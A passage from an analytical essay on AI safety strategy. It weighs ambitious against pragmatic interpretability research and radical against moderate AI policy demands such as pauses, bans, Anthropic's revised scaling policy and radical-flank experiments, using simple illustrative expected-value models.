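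### Two numbers that decide the matter

The disagreement is about how likely a complete solution is to arrive in time and how much a partial one is worth. In the table, a complete solution is worth 100 units, a failed attempt at one is worth nothing, and partial work succeeds 80% of the time. The figures are invented to represent each view.

| View | Chance of a complete solution | Value of a partial solution | Average from aiming for complete | Average from aiming for partial |
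|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 2% | 20 | 2 | 16 |
| Ambitious | 10% | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Superintelligence only | 1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Pragmatic odds, ambitious values | 2% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ambitious odds, pragmatic values | 10% | 20 | 10 | 16 |

The superintelligence-only funder gives complete solutions the lowest chance of success but still prefers them, because it expects partial solutions to be worth so little. Partial work comes out ahead in both mixed rows, so on these figures an ambitious researcher needs to be optimistic about success as well as pessimistic about partial methods.

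If the neuron results tripled the pragmatist's chance of a complete solution from 2% to 6%, someone who values partial solutions at 20 would still aim for one, since the average payoff would be 16, compared with 6 for pursuing a complete solution. Someone who values partial solutions at 5 would switch, because aiming for one would average only 4. But if readable neurons also make partial methods more valuable, as Shone and Dunlap's practical results suggest, even that person might not switch.

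Few people on either side want everyone to make the same choice. Nanda and colleagues agree that basic science might have heavier tails. They want some fraction of the field to do it, but think an additional researcher should usually choose pragmatic work. The commenter who called complete understanding unattainable still wants ambitious projects in the overall portfolio. The field is small enough for a few people to shift the balance. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability.

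### Why researchers choose the middle

A long shot that is good for the field can still be a bad career choice. Suppose a long shot has a 5% chance of a result worth 1,000 units to the world, and a modest project reliably produces 20. The long shot is worth more to the world, averaging 50 units. The researcher's own rewards are much less spread out. If a breakthrough is worth 10 to the researcher's career, steady publication 3 and failure 1, the long shot averages only 1.45, compared with 3 for the modest project. The modest project is then the better career choice unless a failed attempt is worth at least about 2.6, nearly as much as steady publication.

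Funders could provide that insurance through long appointments and temporary support after failure, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does in biomedicine. Small grants leave the recipient to bear the risk of failure. The superintelligence grantmaker mostly gives less than $50,000 at a time, which pays for a year's work at most.

Researchers also need to show progress that others can recognize. The OpenAI researcher says this discourages rigor. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of whether an explanation of a network is correct, so researchers use weaker tests. A paper that applies a somewhat stricter one may look no more impressive than its predecessors, so few people want to write it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticizes the pragmatic turn, admits that it is hard to persuade people to make a slow bet on understanding when they expect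 dangerous AI soon. The superintelligence grantmaker tries to avoid the problem by funding people already doing good work rather than those who write good applications.

A company is unlikely to keep paying for research that never helps it, and a researcher who cares about safety won't want a project that only helps the company. A project's scores for safety and for usefulness to the company therefore multiply, since a zero on either ends the project. If the scores are lognormal, the best choice is usually fairly good at both. Investigating a model's misbehavior is a good example, because it reduces danger and helps the company explain an incident to the public. One commenter thought DeepMind's program suited a large laboratory partly because its goals are easy for others to understand.

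Nanda and colleagues see a bias in the other direction. In their experience, researchers are drawn to elegant methods and open-ended questions, so curiosity-driven work is already too common. Both biases can exist at once. A student may choose a topic for its beauty, then pick a version of it that will produce a paper within a year, and end up with neither a useful tool nor a serious attempt at a breakthrough.

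### What modest projects teach

The pragmatists' best reply is that it is hard to know which long shots to pursue. Nanda and colleagues write that the difficult part is finding out which ideas are great, not persevering with them. Their team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign of progress.

Suppose a team has ten ideas, exactly one of which will work, and enough time to pursue two of them fully. Picking two at random gives a 20% chance of success. If the team first gives each idea a short trial, which the good idea passes 80% of the time and each bad one 20% of the time, it can then pick two at random from those that pass. If fewer than two pass, it makes up the difference at random from those that failed. Its chance of success rises to 62%. Short trials therefore make both ambitious and modest research more productive.

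The gain from trials disappears if the best idea looks no better at first than the others. If it looks worse and passes only 5% of the time, trials cut the chance of success to about 10%, half the chance from choosing at random. The critic who accused the field of giving up made this argument using the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Trials are most useful for ideas whose early versions already do something. A two-week trial probably reveals little about a theory of superintelligence, because there is nothing yet to apply it to.

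### When AI does the research

Cheap AI labor weakens the case for caution by lowering the cost of a failed attempt. Suppose $1 million pays for either one human project with a 5% chance of success or 20 projects by AI agents at $50,000 each. If each agent project has only a 1% chance and the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. The projects may not be independent, since copies of the same model are likely to fail for the same reasons. A researcher who supervises many such attempts also risks less than one who spends years on a single idea.

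AI agents can already do some of the work of interpretability research. In 2025, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reported that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only a few dozen words. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues could use agents to run the experiments and write the descriptions. A human team could not read hundreds of thousands of neurons, but a large number of agents might be able to. A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post therefore suggested judging ambitious projects by whether they could produce useful results with ten years of effort and plenty of AI labor, even if they seem very limited now.

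More attempts also produce more false discoveries. If agents test 1,000 explanations of a network, of which 10 are right, and the test accepts 80% of right explanations and 5% of wrong ones, it will accept about 8 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so only 14% of the accepted explanations are right. A second, independent test with the same accuracy raises that to 72%. A funder who buys 20 times as many attempts should therefore also spend much more on checking them.

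Incremental experiments and theoretical research differ in how hard they are to check. Interpretability researchers can switch off a neuron and see whether the model changes as predicted. In theoretical research, a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether its definitions describe a safe system. If agents get better at whatever they can check easily, automation will speed up incremental experiments more than the theory that the superintelligence grantmaker wants. The grantmaker's answer is to fund automated theoretical research specifically, before the agents' time goes to work that is easier to measure.

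## Are moderate policy demands worth less than half of radical ones?

Campaigners also choose between complete and partial solutions when they decide what to ask of governments and AI companies. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (August 2025), Buck Shlegeris divides people who worry about extinction from AI into radicals and moderates. Radicals, such as the campaign group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seek costly restrictions on how companies develop AI. Moderates look for cheap changes that companies might accept, and try to get companies to spend slightly more on safety. Shlegeris, who leads the research organization Redwood Research, works as a moderate but is enthusiastic about many radical projects.

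### An informed audience

Shlegeris argued that moderates learn more from their work. They have to persuade company staff, who know the technology and notice weak arguments. A moderate asks for something specific, sees whether the company does it, and often hears a well-informed reason if it doesn't. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about AI and whose attention is hard to get. They also have to cooperate with activists who share their goal for unrelated reasons. Shlegeris thinks many radicals end up repeating slogans. But he added that this difference in learning is not a strong reason to think moderates have the better strategy, and that working inside an AI company can also distort a person's judgment.

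Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing things that sound moderate. He cited a forecast of human-level AI around 2050 and a report estimating a 5% risk of catastrophe, both from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Other commenters corrected some details, and he accepted the corrections. They also objected that a few bad predictions by moderates don't refute a claim about incentives. One pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still use moderate methods.

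Another commenter compared moderates to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The commenter argued that nearly all the advantages Shlegeris listed would apply even more to a physicist, and that moderates get good feedback partly because it is easier to find a cheap measure that a company will accept than to change how the world governs AI. The reply was that the two camps share many questions, such as how fast AI will progress and why it is dangerous, and that good feedback helps with those too.

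The streetlight objection matters if sweeping proposals are worth much more than modest ones. Suppose a moderate can always identify the best of ten modest measures, which is worth 3 units. A radical can't tell ten sweeping proposals apart, and one of them is worth 100 units and the rest nothing. A radical who picks at random averages 10 units, more than the moderate gets, despite knowing much less. But if each of the other nine proposals does 8 units of harm, the radical's average falls to 2.8 units, slightly less than the moderate's 3.

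The feedback moderates get also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Several commenters noted that people struggle to see their friends as doing harm, and that company staff will judge a proposal from the company's point of view.

Some people objected to the word "radical" because it suggests that anyone it describes has overestimated the danger. Few people would call it radical to stop AI development if everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them. The label also goes out of date quickly. By September 2026, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) was describing calls for a pause on the most advanced AI as coming from both industry and government.

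### What is half a pause?

By the coin-flip test, a pause in AI development has a convex payoff if half a pause is worth less than half as much as a full one. But half a pause can mean a shorter pause or one that covers fewer developers, and these have different payoff curves.

Suppose five developers would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24, 25, 26, 28 and 30 months, and only the first to arrive matters. If all five pause, the danger is delayed by the length of the pause, so a six-month pause gives exactly half the delay of a one-year pause. The table shows what happens when only some of them pause for a year. It assumes that a careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a careless one has a 40% chance, and that each month of delay lowers both figures by half a percentage point.

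| Who pauses for a year | Delay | Risk if all are careful | Risk if only the leader is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 20% | 20% |
| The leader | 1 month | 19.5% | 39.5% |
| The first two | 2 months | 19% | 39% |
| The first three | 4 months | 18% | 38% |
| The first four | 6 months | 17% | 37% |
| All five | 12 months | 14% | 14% |

The delay is convex in the number of developers who pause, since the last of the five to join adds as much as the other four together. A partial pause still helps a little if all the developers are careful, but if only the leader is, it nearly doubles the risk because a careless developer finishes first. A coin flip between no pause and a pause by all five gives an average risk of 17%, which is far lower than the risk under any partial pause.

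These results depend on the gaps between developers. If the leader were three years ahead of everyone else, it could pause alone for a year and get the whole benefit.

A general pause also has to be verified. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of secretly continuing, the chance that nobody continues is 35%. Inspections that catch and stop half of the cheaters raise that chance to 60%, and inspections that catch nine out of ten raise it to 90%. Even mediocre inspections are therefore useful, which is one of the better arguments for starting with partial measures.

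### Odds and stepping stones

Half the value of the radical demand is the right threshold for the moderate one only if the radical demand is half as likely to succeed. Suppose mandatory safety standards have a 40% chance of becoming law and a ban on more powerful AI has a 5% chance. For a campaigner who can push for only one, the standards are the better choice if they would do more than one-eighth as much good as the ban. At those odds, even a strongly convex payoff may not justify pushing for the ban.

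Polls suggest that the odds do differ. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but preferred an outright ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Most voters therefore seem to rank standards first and no regulation last. A ban could still win if it were the only alternative to doing nothing, so which options reach a vote matters a great deal. Polls like this measure what people choose when asked, but provide little evidence of how strongly they feel or whether the issue would decide their vote.

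Partial measures such as standards may also make a general pause more likely later, because both require inspectors, reporting rules and officials who understand AI. Suppose a general pause is worth 100 units and has a 10% chance of happening, and standards are worth 5 units by themselves. If standards raise the chance of a pause to 15%, they add 10 units in total. But they could lower the chance if they reassure people that the problem has been dealt with, and they do more harm than good if the chance of a pause falls below 5%.

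A moderate law can lead to a stronger one, but only if someone keeps pushing after it passes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, describes how California's legislature passed a privacy law in a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot. Voters strengthened the law two years later, and about twenty states have copied it. But the essay also notes that the European Union has delayed and weakened its AI Act, and that interest in preparing for pandemics faded as life returned to normal after COVID.

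### Four proposals from 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards its models would need at each level of capability. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development in some circumstances. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in the new policy that a pause by one developer alone would let the least careful companies determine how fast AI advances, while the careful ones could no longer do safety research.

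The last column of the table shows this case. It assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, that they are close behind, and that they would not follow its example. On the table's figures, a leader who pauses alone lowers the average risk only if there is at least a 76% chance that all the others will join in. A promise to pause if others do avoids this gamble, but everyone can wait for someone else, and outsiders can't tell who would keep their word. In June, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic proposed a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause, which such promises need.

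The change also reduced trust in the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic supported the change and pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought the policy was binding. Commenters quoted a passage from an earlier description of such policies, which said that developers would delay AI "if needed" and made no exception for competition. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Yudkowsky commented that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Abandoning a promise that no longer makes sense may be right in the individual case, but it makes later promises less credible, including a promise to join a general pause.

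Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made a much more radical proposal in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

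Some supporters work at AI companies. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Cerón Uribe accepts that the payoff has fat tails on both sides but rejects the gamble, which implies a concave value function or a belief that the bad tail is larger.

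The ban also depends on there being a threshold of capability beyond which the danger rises steeply, and on lawmakers being able to find it. They could set it so high that the ban comes too late, or so low that it forbids useful systems. The phrase "match or exceed" could arguably cover some AI that already exists.

An American ban would also pause only part of the world's AI development. If the first four developers in the table were American and the fifth was not, even a permanent ban would delay dangerous AI by only six months. To address this, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the ban would not wait for other countries to agree. The bill's supporters therefore need to believe that America's example and bargaining power would lead other countries to join. Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican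 Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but Transformer noted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI laws would still need President Trump's signature.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security makes moderate demands. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on November 9 and promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

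Supporters of the Call have to assume that partial coverage is worth having, which is reasonable for incident alerts. A warning from one company helps every other company that receives it, even if some never join, so the first few members provide benefits. A pause with the same few members would be nearly useless. Whether the Call leads to anything stronger depends on whether the stepping-stone argument is right, and because the Call has no deadlines, it puts little pressure on anyone to take the next step.

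Three weeks later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The plan assumes that the danger grows gradually enough for evidence gathered at one limit to help developers judge the risk at the next. It also needs nearly every leading developer to take part, for the same reason that a pause does.

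The limits would need a measure of models' ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that this misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If developers can make models more capable without improving their scores, the limits bind only those who don't try to get around them, and the agreement turns back into a partial pause.

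### Do extreme demands help moderate ones?

Campaigners don't have to treat a ban and standards as rival proposals if asking for a ban makes standards look reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and disagree about whether it helps or hurts the moderates. Historical cases can't easily settle this, since groups may turn radical because the moderates are already succeeding or failing.

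*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about an activist group whose demands and tactics were each randomly set to be moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, for example, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

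The table shows how average support changed when the first group was radical instead of moderate. The demand figures are averages across both kinds of tactics.

| The first group's | Its own support (animal rights, 7-point scale) | Support for the moderate group (animal rights, 7-point scale) | Support for the moderate group (climate, 100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tactics were radical | −0.95 | +0.24 | +3.8 |
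| demands were radical | −1.93 | +0.04 | +0.5 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments, apparently because the group looked less extreme by comparison and people identified with it more. The effect was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54% of the time.

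Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates, and the climate experiment was large enough to make an effect of more than about three points unlikely. But they lowered support for the group that made them by nearly two points out of seven. This is the more relevant result for AI policy because most people who want a ban on superintelligence ask for it peacefully. The experiments give no reason to expect that demanding a ban will make standards more or less popular.

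Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favor a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. In real life, people may remember only that some activists are extreme. Later experiments also found that the effect depends on circumstances:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found that a violent flank increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American one with 455, the main effect was that the radicals lost support, and Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* notes that the moderates' gain wasn't significant.
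- *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that radical climate activists helped a moderate group only if it distanced itself from them. It gained nothing if it endorsed what they did.
- In experiments that Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes, extreme protests reduced support for the protesters. One of the experiments also found that they increased concern about climate change and people's intention to act.

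None of these experiments was about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarizes the closest evidence, which comes from tests of messages. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. This suggests that campaigners who begin with extinction may find it hard to recruit people, though it doesn't show how their message affects support for other groups. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States come closer to testing that. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

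The views of powerful people may matter more than average support. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, points to a former White House adviser on AI who had said the private sector should be left to "cook". The adviser later approvingly shared an article arguing that AI development should stop immediately if its leaders' direst warnings were true. Elmore sees this as a rapid change in which ideas are acceptable. She may be right, but AI also changed a great deal over that period, so we can't tell how much of the shift activists caused.

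AI activism now also has a violent fringe. In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house (Nolan 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*). The man arrested for the attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. The Austrian result suggests that condemning violence matters. Simpson and colleagues add that opponents can reverse the effect by persuading the public that the moderates and radicals are one group. A gain of a quarter of a point on a survey scale is also a very poor argument for violence.

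### Why one organization struggles to do both

A movement can make both moderate and radical demands by dividing its people among organizations. Radical groups can create public demand for action, and moderates can turn that demand into policy. PauseAI says that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but could not act without public support. A politician in that position needs public support more than another policy paper. Once that support exists, someone still has to write a law that works and explain it to the companies.

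One organization has trouble making both radical and moderate demands because each audience hears what it tells the other. If a group demands a ban but says it would accept reporting rules, legislators will offer it reporting rules. If it asks a company for a small change while calling for the company's work to be illegal, staff may stop taking its calls. Moderates in the Austrian experiment also benefited only if they distanced themselves from the radicals, and a group can't distance itself from its own demands.

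Members will also disagree. In the discussion of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, people argued over PauseAI's attitude to technical safety research. One commenter complained that many people regard cautious support for some of this research as a moderate position, and called it "insane". A research organization and a protest group could have taken different positions on the question.

The division of labor makes it harder to know what experts believe. Suppose 20% of AI safety experts think a ban is necessary and always say so. If nobody else asks for a ban, a legislator knows that any expert who calls for one means it. If 30% of the other experts also call for a ban, to make standards look moderate, the chance that an expert who calls for one means it falls to 45%. The tactic makes experts who sincerely want a ban less credible and, on the evidence from Simpson and colleagues, gains little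 or nothing in return.

Moderates can mislead people in the opposite direction. If experts who privately favor a ban ask only for standards, legislators will conclude that standards are enough. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes one remedy, which is to find people who privately support a ban and persuade them to say so publicly. These people could still spend their working hours on more modest measures, as long as they are open about why.

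Shlegeris accepts that moderates speak less freely about AI companies, but says this matters little for his own thinking because he can be blunt in private. He agrees that it matters more for what the wider group believes. Legislators and the public may hear only a milder version of the opinion he gives in private, and outsiders who could correct that private opinion don't get the chance.
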